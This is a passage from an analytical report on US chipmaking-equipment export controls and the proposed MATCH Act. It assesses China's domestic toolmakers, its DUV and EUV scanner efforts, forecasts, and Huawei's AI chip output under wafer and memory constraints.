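| Etching (world figures: dry etching) | 2% | 11% | 10% | 37% |
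| Cleaning | – | – | 23% | 30% |
| Deposition | 2% | 7% | – | – |
| Lithography | little different | 4% at most | – | – |
| Packaging and testing | – | – | 19% | 36% |

Chinese toolmakers didn't gain most where the curbs were tightest, which suggests the curbs weren't the main cause of China's effort. Washington and its allies have restricted advanced lithography most tightly, and China gained almost nothing there before 2025. The domestic share nearly doubled both for packaging and testing tools, which the curbs have mostly left alone, and for tools that work on the wafer. Allen similarly concludes, from a review of China's targets for 2025 by the equity research firm Bernstein, that the difficulty of the technology predicted China's progress better than the controls did.

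This comparison is imperfect because the curbs can also affect tools they don't cover. A chipmaker that fears the next round of curbs has reason to replace its packaging tools too. The most recent world figures also suggest the opposite conclusion. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that in 2025 Chinese companies gained ground in etching, deposition and ion implantation but lost ground in every major category of packaging and testing equipment. The boom in AI chips may explain some of the losses, because it has raised spending on advanced packaging in Taiwan and South Korea, where Chinese toolmakers sell little.

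The boom also makes Chinese toolmakers' results harder to interpret. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of the ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026. AMEC is spending 3.5 billion yuan on a larger plant to meet demand (Yicai, *China's AMEC to Invest USD520 Million to Boost Chip Equipment Capacity*, 2026). But *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion* (Chen, 2026) names AI investment and new memory factories as causes, alongside the replacement of imports. A worldwide equipment shortage has also pushed some Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers.

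Growth in demand can't be the only explanation, though, because Chinese toolmakers were taking business from foreign ones. China's total purchases of chipmaking equipment were flat in 2025, at about $49 billion. In the year to March 2026, sales to China by Japan's five largest toolmakers fell by 12%, their first decline.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had an unpublished rule requiring chipmakers that want approval for new capacity to show that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they relax the rule for advanced production lines because China doesn't yet make all the necessary equipment. The rule applies even to equipment that foreign companies may still sell to China.

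A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Reuters that chipmakers such as SMIC "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the American restrictions of 2023 left them no choice. That account supports Fouquet's argument. But the Chinese government can also create customers without a foreign ban, by ordering factories to buy Chinese tools. Once officials think a Chinese scanner is good enough, they could extend the rule to lithography.

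State-affiliated buyers also placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025. The orders totaled around 850 million yuan, an average of about 2 million yuan each, so most must have been for parts. The total is less than the price of two of ASML's immersion scanners.

### What studies of export controls have found

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of American export controls by comparing affected Chinese companies with similar unaffected ones. The results conflict, mostly because the controls differ.

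The best evidence that curbs can backfire comes from an older rule. In June 2007 the US tightened controls on exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The draft covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this revision as a natural experiment. With data on about 10,000 Chinese companies up to 2013, it compares those that had imported restricted products before 2007 with those that had imported only the products officials dropped.

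The affected companies' imports of restricted goods from the US fell by almost 90% relative to the comparison group. They found only some of what they needed in other countries. Their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%.

The study's result for Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods matters more here, because a Chinese toolmaker is in the same position as those suppliers. Their patent applications in the restricted fields rose by 361%, but from a low base. For every hundred suppliers, applications went from about two a year to about nine.

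The evidence has some weak points. When Liu and colleagues matched the importing companies more closely, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, though the rise in patents was. Their records of who supplied whom begin in 2014, so a company that became a supplier because of the rule would appear to have been one all along. Patents also don't show that a company can build a machine that works all day in a factory.

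The Entity List seems to reduce patenting by the Chinese companies on it. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) identified 182 companies on the list in a sample of about 28,000 Chinese firms with patents. It compared patenting by those added between 2013 and 2019, before and after they were added, with patenting by similar companies in the same sector that were not on the list. Being added reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when frequently cited patents were given more weight. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors.

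A listed company may also keep its inventions secret, or patent them through a subsidiary that isn't on the list, and either would look like a decline in patenting. But the link to American collaborators suggests that at least part of the decline is real. Cao and colleagues also found slightly more patenting in the fields that supply technology to the restricted ones, which agrees with the results for suppliers after 2007.

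Other economists had reported that listed companies step up their research, but often measured research spending as a share of assets. In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) used data for 2015 to 2022 and a matched comparison group. They found that listed companies' assets shrank while their research spending didn't change significantly. This raised the ratio of research spending to assets, which could explain the earlier findings. They also found that the companies under the strictest licensing policy received more government subsidies.

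Their figures also show that Huawei's research budget was growing faster before the US added the company to its Entity List in May 2019. The budget grew by about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018 and by about 12% a year over the next four years, most of which came after the listing. The later growth was still remarkable for a company whose sales had collapsed.

A newer estimate of the damage is much larger. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) followed public and private companies from 2012 to 2024. They estimate that listing cuts revenue by 58% and employment by 33% but doesn't generally put companies out of business. They couldn't see whether listed companies had moved work into new, unlisted ones, so the true loss may be smaller.

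These findings are more consistent than they first appear. A company usually suffers when it loses its foreign partners, but a Chinese company that sells a substitute for a restricted import usually gains. Under the 2007 rule, these suppliers gained customers and could mostly still buy foreign parts. The MATCH Act would also give Chinese toolmakers more customers, but it is meant to cut off their foreign parts, and none of these studies tested that combination.

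### Supercomputers, satellites and jet engines

In February 2015 the US put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, which stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. Sixteen months later China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which was nearly three times as fast and ran on Chinese processors. Work on those processors must have started well before the ban, because a new processor takes years to design and an earlier Sunway computer had used Chinese processors in 2011. TaihuLight therefore doesn't prove that curbs backfire, although people often cite it as proof.

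Tianhe-2 is a fairer test. When its engineers couldn't get Intel accelerators, they designed their own, and the upgraded machine entered the world rankings in 2018, well behind schedule. So the ban both delayed the computer and produced a Chinese substitute. The comparison with scanners fails because the engineers only had to design a chip, which someone else's factory could print with foreign machines. A scanner maker needs lenses, lasers and stages that few companies can build. A state laboratory can also tolerate one expensive, unreliable computer, whereas a chip factory needs dozens of scanners that rarely stop.

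The US satellite rules of 1999 show the risk of acting alone. After American companies helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches, Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of military goods, so that even sales to allies needed State Department approval. European manufacturers responded by making satellites with no restricted American parts, and China bought and launched some of them. American companies lost business around the world. China later developed its own large communications satellite and sold it to countries such as Nigeria and Venezuela, though the first two built failed in orbit.

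Something similar has happened with chipmaking tools. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) finds that exports of this equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose significantly after Washington's unilateral restrictions. Competitors did not gain all of those sales, since the US companies Applied Materials and KLA have factories in Singapore and could ship from there. The satellite case therefore supports the MATCH Act's main idea, that controls work badly unless allies join. It is weaker evidence on whether a joint ban would create a Chinese rival, because China could always buy European satellites. If a ban covered both ASML and Nikon, China would have no other foreign source of immersion scanners.

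Jet engines are the closest example of what China does when foreign sales continue. In 2009 COMAC, China's state-owned airliner manufacturer, chose an engine for its C919 from CFM, a joint venture of America's General Electric and France's Safran. The same year the state set up a company to build a Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A. CFM kept delivering engines, apart from a few weeks in 2025 when Washington suspended the export licences. By then the Chinese engine had been in development for sixteen years and no airline was flying it.

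This case gives both sides some support. The state paid for a substitute even though the foreign engine was on sale, as the bill's supporters would expect. But COMAC had little reason to hurry and the substitute was slow to arrive, which fits Fouquet's view. The delay may have had another cause, though, since jet engines take everyone a long time to develop. After the 1989 arms embargo, China could buy Russian fighter engines but not Western ones, and its own still took about two decades to enter wide service. Aviation regulators also won't approve an airliner engine that still needs work, whereas a chip factory can safely try out a poor scanner on a few layers.

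Solar panels offer a comparison for all three cases because the US never restricted the equipment for making solar cells. That equipment resembles simpler chipmaking equipment, and China now dominates that industry anyway.

### Money, customers and parts

Export curbs can speed up a Chinese toolmaker's progress because the state gives it more money and chipmakers have to buy from it. They can also slow it down by cutting off foreign parts and expertise. Whether a curb backfires depends on which effect is larger, and that can change from one curb to the next.

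Money probably matters least. According to an earlier CSET paper on China's progress in chipmaking equipment, the funding available to Chinese toolmakers already exceeded what such a young industry could use efficiently. More money can't replace a decade of experience in polishing lenses. Subsidies do help toolmakers survive while they sell at low prices, which they may have to do, since Hsiao found that profit margins mostly didn't rise with sales in 2026.

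Customers matter much more. According to the same CSET paper, Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find chipmakers willing to help them refine their machines. The curbs quickly changed that, giving Chinese toolmakers an opening. In October 2022, days after the US announced its new rules, an employee of a foreign equipment company in China said in a Reuters report carried by Deccan Herald that managers had told staff "to relax for a couple of months".

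The loss of parts and expertise is harder to measure, because companies rarely publish what they couldn't buy. Since October 2022, Chinese makers of advanced tools have lost legal access to many American components and to help from American engineers. American patent applications in China also fell by 12 to 40% in the fields that Washington restricted, relative to other fields, according to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025). That is weak evidence of lost know-how, because Chinese engineers can read the same patents when companies file them elsewhere, and the greater loss is of skills that are never patented.

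Parts supply still seems to hold some Chinese toolmakers back. Li (2026) reports in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that they have record orders into 2027, but that slow delivery of components could delay the revenue. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that SMEE says it now buys more than 90% of the key components for its chip-production systems in China. If so, a ban on parts would affect fewer of SMEE's key components than before, although the last few may be the hardest to replace.

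A ban on parts can also create customers for Chinese suppliers. When Lam Research could no longer service some of its machines in China after the 2023 restrictions, Naura developed replacements for their worn electrostatic chucks, and so learned to make a component it could use in its own tools. The same could happen with scanners if the MATCH Act ended their servicing, though a scanner's optics are much harder to copy than a chuck.

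For immersion scanners, the curbs probably changed adoption more than invention. In 2021, before any curb restricted these machines, the Chinese press expected SMEE to sell one, perhaps by the end of that year. A supplier planned to finish a plant for the optics by September 2023. Production began in 2026, more than a year after the deadline set in 2015. The deadline was probably always too optimistic, but China clearly wanted the machine and was building it. Without the curbs, China might have had a prototype at about the same time, then waited years for a chipmaker willing to tolerate its faults. A delay of several years before Chinese factories relied on it seems a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it.

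The MATCH Act could speed up only the work that remains. Suppose a Chinese scanner needs another R years of development, and a ban makes the work faster by a fraction g, after allowing for lost parts. The ban then brings the machine forward by

R − R ÷ (1 + g) years.

If the curbs speed up China's work by 25%, a machine that was ten years away arrives two years early, and one that was four years away arrives less than ten months early. If lost parts outweigh the extra customers and the work goes 20% slower, a four-year project takes five years. The danger of creating a rival is therefore greatest for the machines that China is furthest from building. China has already begun to produce DUV scanners, so the ban can save it less time on those, unless making them reliable turns out to be most of the work.

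## How good China's own machines are

China is building immersion scanners in Shanghai and has a prototype in Shenzhen that makes EUV light. As far as anyone has reported, neither has made a chip for sale. Both projects are secret, and most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources, company claims and patents.

### The Shanghai scanner

The Information reported in *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* on 27 July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion machines, according to two people familiar with the matter. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and the first would go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory chipmaker CXMT.

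Two days later The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that named the company as Aishengna, the state firm that took in engineers from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Reuters cited one person, who also said the machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its work.

Earlier reporting makes the story believable. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng and hoped to use it in production from 2027. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address in company records, so their scanners probably have the same or closely related designs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, Yuliangsheng seems to have delivered three machines for testing by late 2025.

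DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) went further than Reuters, reporting on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. Five was the planned output for the whole year, so the count may include Yuliangsheng's test machines. No chipmaker has since confirmed a delivery or published a test result.

SMEE still builds scanners under its own name. In November it showed a new generation and said they were moving into volume production, DIGITIMES reported. But SMEE's record is a reason for caution. It built a prototype of a dry 193-nanometre scanner in 2011 and has sold almost none since, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Tom's Hardware, however, lists the model as in mass production by May 2025. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, an executive at a Chinese toolmaker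 described an SMEE machine that had been in a customer's factory for a year and "still doesn't work properly".

In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced that the company had built an immersion scanner, but soon deleted the post. SMEE exhibited one at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2026, according to *'아이성나'로 이어지는 DUV 생태계 해부* (배, 2026), but a trade fair exhibit doesn't show how well a scanner runs.

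The drop in ASML's share price on the day of The Information's report is poor evidence of how good the scanner is. The shares fell 8.5% in Amsterdam, according to NL Times' *ASML stocks fall after reports of China producing advanced chip machines* (2026), a loss Tom's Hardware put at about $44 billion. Two other Dutch equipment companies, Besi and ASMI, fell nearly 10% and over 7% the same day, and neither makes scanners. Investors were probably worried more generally about Western toolmakers' sales in China.

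### What a factory needs from a scanner

The day after the report, JP Morgan's analysts wrote that producing a handful of immersion machines was not the same as producing machines fit for high-volume manufacturing, which they said depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. Paul Triolo, who follows technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, likewise said it was very difficult to build an immersion machine that is commercially viable while "running 24 hours, seven days a week, for an entire year" (Liu, 2026, *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*).

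Resolution may be the Chinese scanner's smallest problem. The press calls it a 28-nanometre machine, after a generation of chips, but if its lens is as wide as ASML's, it could print patterns about as fine as any immersion scanner can. In principle, it could then make 7-nanometre chips by multiple patterning, as SMIC does with ASML's machines.

Whether it could do so in practice depends largely on overlay. The finest wires in a 28-nanometre chip have a half-pitch of about 45 nanometres, so an overlay error of 5 nanometres is a ninth of a line's width, which a chipmaker can probably tolerate. In the double-patterning example given earlier, the same error would close more than a quarter of a 19-nanometre gap. A scanner with that error can therefore be quite good for 28-nanometre chips but almost useless for 7-nanometre ones.

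The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's scanner with the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in 2008. The table gives ASML's approximate figures for that model and for the later one that China has bought in large numbers.

| Machine | Overlay on one machine | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| ASML NXT:1950i (2008) | 2.5 nm | 175 |
| ASML NXT:1980Di (2015) | 1.6 nm | 275 |
| Chinese immersion scanner (2026) | Not published | Not published |

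If the Chinese scanner performs like the NXT:1950i, it is less precise than every DUV machine on the Dutch and European control lists.

In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan for a scanner that uses 248-nanometre light. The contract called for a resolution of 110 nanometres and an overlay of 15 nanometres, which is the closest thing to a published Chinese specification. These figures suggest what SMEE could promise a customer at the time. They are a poor guide to Aishengna's machine, because 248-nanometre scanners are simpler machines that print coarse layers and don't need the precision of an immersion scanner.

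Scanners also have to match each other, because every lens distorts the image slightly in its own way. If one machine prints two successive layers, both have the same distortion and line up, but if two machines print them, the differences add to the overlay error. For the NXT:1980Di, the error grows from 1.6 nanometres with one machine to about 2.5 with two. Tom's Hardware gives 2.5 nanometres as the overlay of ASML's current flagship immersion machines, which is probably also a figure for two machines, since ASML's best models achieve 1.50 or less on their own.

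A factory can avoid the mismatch between scanners by sending each wafer back to the same scanner for every critical layer, but then wafers pile up whenever that scanner is busy or broken. Aishengna's machines will also have to match ASML's, because the two will work side by side for years. Chipmakers will probably use Aishengna's first on coarse layers, where a mismatch does less harm.

Output depends on speed and uptime, the share of time a machine is able to run. ASML's fastest immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour. At 95% uptime, each can expose about 7,500 a day. If the Chinese scanner matched the speed of the NXT:1950i but had an uptime of only 70%, it would expose about 2,900 a day. The 20 machines planned for 2027 would then match the output of about eight of ASML's fastest. ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year.

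Rare faults are another difficulty because engineers have to see a fault several times before they can trace it. Suppose a fault stops a scanner once every 20,000 hours on average. Engineers running five machines nonstop would see it about twice a year, while those running 50 would see it more than 20 times. China's small fleet therefore slows the learning needed to make more machines worth installing. Even an exact copy of an ASML scanner would not come with this experience. TrendForce (2025) similarly argues that ASML's supply chain and three decades of feedback from high-volume manufacturing protect it more than the design of its machines does.

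### Who makes the parts

Aishengna hasn't named its suppliers, so any list of them is partly guesswork. Many critical components still come from Japan, and late deliveries limited planned 2026 output to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware.

The light source of an immersion scanner is a laser that fires thousands of pulses a second at 193 nanometres. The pulses must have nearly identical energy, and also nearly identical wavelengths, because a glass lens focuses each wavelength at a slightly different distance. ASML's Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton dominate the market for these lasers. RSLaser, a Beijing company, makes lasers for both 193 and 248 nanometres and is considered a likely supplier to Aishengna, though nobody has confirmed it. China may be catching up faster in light sources than in other parts of the scanner, as analysts at the bank UBS found a surge of Chinese patents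 in light sources and lasers.

The lens is much harder to make. Two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in Changchun and Shanghai, do most of the country's research on scanner optics. Yet *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the leading Chinese immersion machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. The lenses most likely came from existing ASML machines or through middlemen. If they came from old scanners, China would have to take apart one ASML machine for each machine it built, and could hardly keep up production of 20 a year.

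SMEE's claim to buy more than 90% of key components in China doesn't contradict this, since it concerns SMEE's own machines. A percentage of components is also a poor measure of independence, because a scanner with 99% Chinese components could still be useless without a foreign projection lens.

The wafer stage carries the wafer under the lens and has to stop, turn and speed up many times a minute while holding its position to within about a nanometre. In an immersion machine, it must also avoid forming bubbles in the water or leaving droplets behind, which would spoil the pattern. U-Precision, founded by a team from Tsinghua University, is China's best-known stage maker, but its role in Aishengna's machine is also unconfirmed.

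Aishengna's engineers presumably write the control software, since no outside supplier is known. The software measures the unevenness of each wafer, predicts how the lens will warm up during exposure and corrects for both as the stage moves. Writing it may be easier than polishing a lens, but tuning it takes data from real production. Chinese chipmakers can help. An engineer at the toolmaker Naura told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers share the formulas and settings from their foreign machines with local toolmakers.

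Even a wholly Chinese scanner would need foreign supplies. The light-sensitive coating on the wafer, called photoresist, has to suit the wavelength of the scanner's light. Chinese companies hold less than 1% of the market for immersion photoresist, according to James (2026) in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Japanese companies make most of the rest. Photoresist also spoils within months, so China can't stockpile it the way it stockpiles machines.

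For now, these gaps support the MATCH Act sponsors' bet on a shortage of parts. If late Japanese deliveries can limit Aishengna to five machines, a Japanese ban on those parts could probably stop it for a time. But Japan can already ban those parts without a ban on ASML's scanners, so the gaps are a better argument for restricting parts than for restricting whole machines.

### The EUV prototype

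Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported in December 2025 that a government project had finished building an EUV prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said the machine was producing EUV light but had not made working chips. By August 2026 it had still not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus, but the prototype fills most of a factory floor because the team enlarged it to get more power.

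Former ASML engineers led the work, some of them using false names even inside the laboratory. The team took parts from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts of DUV and EUV machines. A camera records each graduate's work, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved.

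The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

Optics are the main gap in EUV as well. An EUV mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light that reaches it, and the light bounces off roughly eleven surfaces between source and wafer, so about 2% arrives (0.7 to the 11th power). If each mirror reflected 65% instead, less than 1% would arrive, under half as much. The mirrors must also be almost atomically smooth, or they blur the pattern. The Changchun institute made the prototype operational by guiding EUV light through its optics, but the optics still need a great deal of refinement.

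Several teams in China are working on the EUV light source. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's production machines use about 600 watts of EUV light, while a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, leads a team in Shanghai whose source converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light. A commercial source needs to convert about 5.5%, so Lin's design would need about 60% more laser power to produce the same amount of light.

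In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source and claimed that 90% of its parts were Chinese. Mass production is still three to five years away, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026).

The power of the light source limits how many wafers a machine can expose. If a 600-watt machine needs 10 seconds of light for each wafer, the same machine with 100 watts needs a minute and can't expose more than 60 wafers an hour. With 15 watts it needs nearly seven minutes, which limits it to nine an hour, enough for research but not for a chip factory. These figures also assume mirrors as good as Zeiss's and a source that maintains its power for months. Li names long-term stability as one of the start-up's main problems.

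It is unclear how much of the Shenzhen prototype's light source is Chinese technology. Tom's Hardware mentions another account, perhaps of the same prototype, in which the machine was built around an intercepted light source from Cymer. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). His statement strengthens the evidence that the project exists, but two weeks later Jo wrote in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) that ASML was still far ahead.

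### ASML's path as a yardstick

ASML went through the same stages, and its dates show how long each of them can take:

- 2001: ASML builds its first working EUV prototype.
- 2006: it ships demonstration machines to research centres.
- 2008: AMD and IBM make a test chip with one of them.
- 2010: it ships a full prototype of a production machine.
- 2019: TSMC and Samsung use EUV in volume production.

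Volume production came 18 years after ASML's first prototype and 13 years after its demonstration machines. At the same pace, China would reach volume production in 2043 if its prototype of early 2025 is comparable to ASML's first prototype, or in 2038 if it is comparable to the demonstration machines. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, compares it to the demonstration machines, which is generous because those could print wafers.

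The Chinese government wants its EUV project to produce working chips in 2028. ASML's customers reached that stage in 2008 and began volume production eleven years later, in 2019. People on the Chinese project consider 2030 a realistic date for working chips. If they meet it and then also take eleven years, China would have EUV in volume production in 2041.

China has good reasons to expect a faster pace. It can skip dead ends that took ASML years, such as using xenon instead of tin to make the light. It has hired people who remember how ASML solved its problems, and hackers have broken into ASML several times. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that China's project was feasible because commercial EUV machines now exist, and that only the timing was in question. The AI Futures Project says AI could speed up software, simulation and, later,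 experiments.

Other differences suggest that China will move more slowly than ASML did. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf were already world leaders when ASML turned to EUV, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university laboratories. ASML also had TSMC, Intel and Samsung to test its machines. SMIC is a weaker partner, because its yields on advanced chips are low and it can't buy some of the best etching and measuring tools. Its engineers will therefore find it harder to tell whether the scanner was at fault when a wafer fails.

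AI's effect is the hardest to judge. It may speed up any work that engineers can do on a computer, but someone still has to polish each mirror and run each wafer, and China is furthest behind in optics and reliability.

### Forecasts

| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis (March 2026) | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" machines by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project (June 2026) | Large-scale use for 7-nanometre chips, 2032 to 2038 | Large-scale use for 5-nanometre chips, 2037 to 2044 |
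| UBS (September 2026) | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within a decade |

The forecasts differ in large part because forecasters define success differently. The AI Futures Project points out that Patel's "pre-commercial" could describe ASML's EUV machines at any time from 2006 to 2019. So even if Patel is right about 2030, China could still be ten years from volume production at that point.

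TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume by about 2031. That forecast doesn't require the machines to be capable of making 7-nanometre chips. UBS based its estimate on patents for light sources and lasers, which put China roughly where ASML was in 2004, when ASML shipped its first immersion scanner. ASML took another eleven years to reach the NXT:1980Di. At the same pace, China would have an equivalent machine in 2037, which is within the AI Futures Project's range.

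The AI Futures Project admits that its own method is crude. One version adds the 30 years between the world's first DUV machine and TSMC's 7-nanometre production to 2002, when SMEE was founded. This gives 2032, but it counts SMEE's years of failure as progress. Another version treats Yuliangsheng's prototype as equal to ASML's machines of 2007 and arrives at 2033 to 2036. This is more convincing, though its starting point relies on a press report. The forecast was made before the news from Aishengna. Five test machines in 2026 are roughly in line with it, so the news gives little reason to revise it, but 20 working machines in 2027 would justify a revision.

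Leading figures in China's chip industry seem to expect something similar. In March 2026 SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of YMTC and Naura, among others, described the country's toolmakers as "small, fragmented, and weak". For the five-year plan ending in 2030, they proposed a reliable all-Chinese production line for 28-nanometre chips, stable production at 14 nanometres and only a trial line at 7. Since they were asking the state for more support, they had reason to make the industry look weak, but also to promise results. Under these goals, large-scale 7-nanometre production with Chinese scanners would begin in the early 2030s at the earliest.

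Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, told Nikkei Asia that China might need five, ten or fifteen years and was highly unlikely to compete with ASML, but that the result could be "good enough for China". A factory that can't buy anything better can make up for slow machines by installing more of them, so low speed mainly raises its costs. Poor overlay is harder to make up for, because adding machines doesn't make each one more precise.

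## What a cut-off would do to China's AI chip production

For the next few years, nearly all of China's advanced chips will come from scanners that ASML has already delivered. The MATCH Act would stop China from buying more immersion machines. It would also end ASML's repairs if the Commerce Department refused to license them. In the long run, this could considerably reduce China's output of AI chips. But over the first two years, a shortage of memory will probably limit production more than a shortage of working scanners.

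### How SMIC makes Ascend chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and increasingly relies on SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, to make their logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. SMIC prints the finest layers on ASML's immersion scanners with quadruple patterning, which halves the spacing of the lines twice. SemiAnalysis notes that such methods can be economical below 7 nanometres, and that a chipmaker could produce even the tightest wires of TSMC's 5-nanometre process without EUV.

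By October 2024 SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of an earlier chip, the Ascend 910B, on processes of roughly 7 and 6 nanometres, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*. SMIC allegedly uses ASML's NXT:2000i and later machines for its second-generation 7-nanometre process, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* reported in 2024. The Dutch government has restricted those machines since 2023, so SMIC would struggle to replace them even under today's rules.

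Yield matters more for AI chips than for phone chips because the dies are so large. One defect usually ruins a die, and a large die is more likely to have one. If defects fall evenly across the wafer,

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area).

The research group Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls as dies get larger with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips work, the wafer has about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. At the same defect density, about 18% of the 910C's dies and 35% of the 950's would work.

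A standard wafer has room for roughly 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller, so SMIC would get about 14 good larger dies per wafer or 50 good smaller ones. Each smaller die does less work, but the wafer still provides more than twice as much usable silicon, which probably explains the new design. The 70% figure is Epoch AI's assumption, since SMIC doesn't publish its yields. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, puts the yield of SMIC's 5-nanometre process as low as 20% and its cost 40 to 50% above TSMC's.

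### How many wafers Huawei needs

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Based on their rated specifications, the 2026 chips would match the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s by the same measure, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

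About 1.07 million of the Huawei chips are 950s, which need 2.14 million good dies. At 50 good dies per wafer, making them takes about 3,600 wafers a month. The other 430,000 chips are 910Cs. If SMIC made all of their dies too, the total would rise to nearly 9,000 wafers a month, but Huawei has probably used some of the TSMC dies it obtained through a shell company in 2024.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a "conservative" estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts China's advanced output in February 2026 at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably also a month. The lower figure may be actual output, while the higher one may be what the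 equipment could produce.

Even 20,000 wafers is about twice what the Ascend chips need. SMIC also uses those wafers for other customers, including Huawei's phone business and Cambricon, a smaller designer that wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Making 10 million phone chips of the size above in a year would take about 2,600 wafers a month, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. If SMIC lost capacity, the Chinese government could have it make fewer phone chips to maintain AI chip production.

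### The shortage of memory

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), DRAM dies stacked on top of one another and placed beside the logic dies. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Epoch estimates that the Chinese producers CXMT and XMC can supply enough for only about 240,000 Ascend chips this year. Huawei fitted half of its planned 2026 output with slower memory instead.

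In late November, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without saying who made it. The shortage has also raised prices. Huawei increased the price of the Ascend 950DT, its version with HBM, by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000), according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026).

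Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. At the yields assumed above, this would take about 7,000 wafers a month from SMIC. If SMIC put AI chips first, it could supply that many even after losing half of the lower estimate of its capacity.

FDD Action, which supports the bill, accepts that China needs memory, packaging and logic chips to increase its computing power. It argues, perhaps rightly, that Congress has real leverage only over logic chips, because memory and packaging are hard to control. But cutting the supply of logic chips achieves little while Huawei is short of the memory to use with them.

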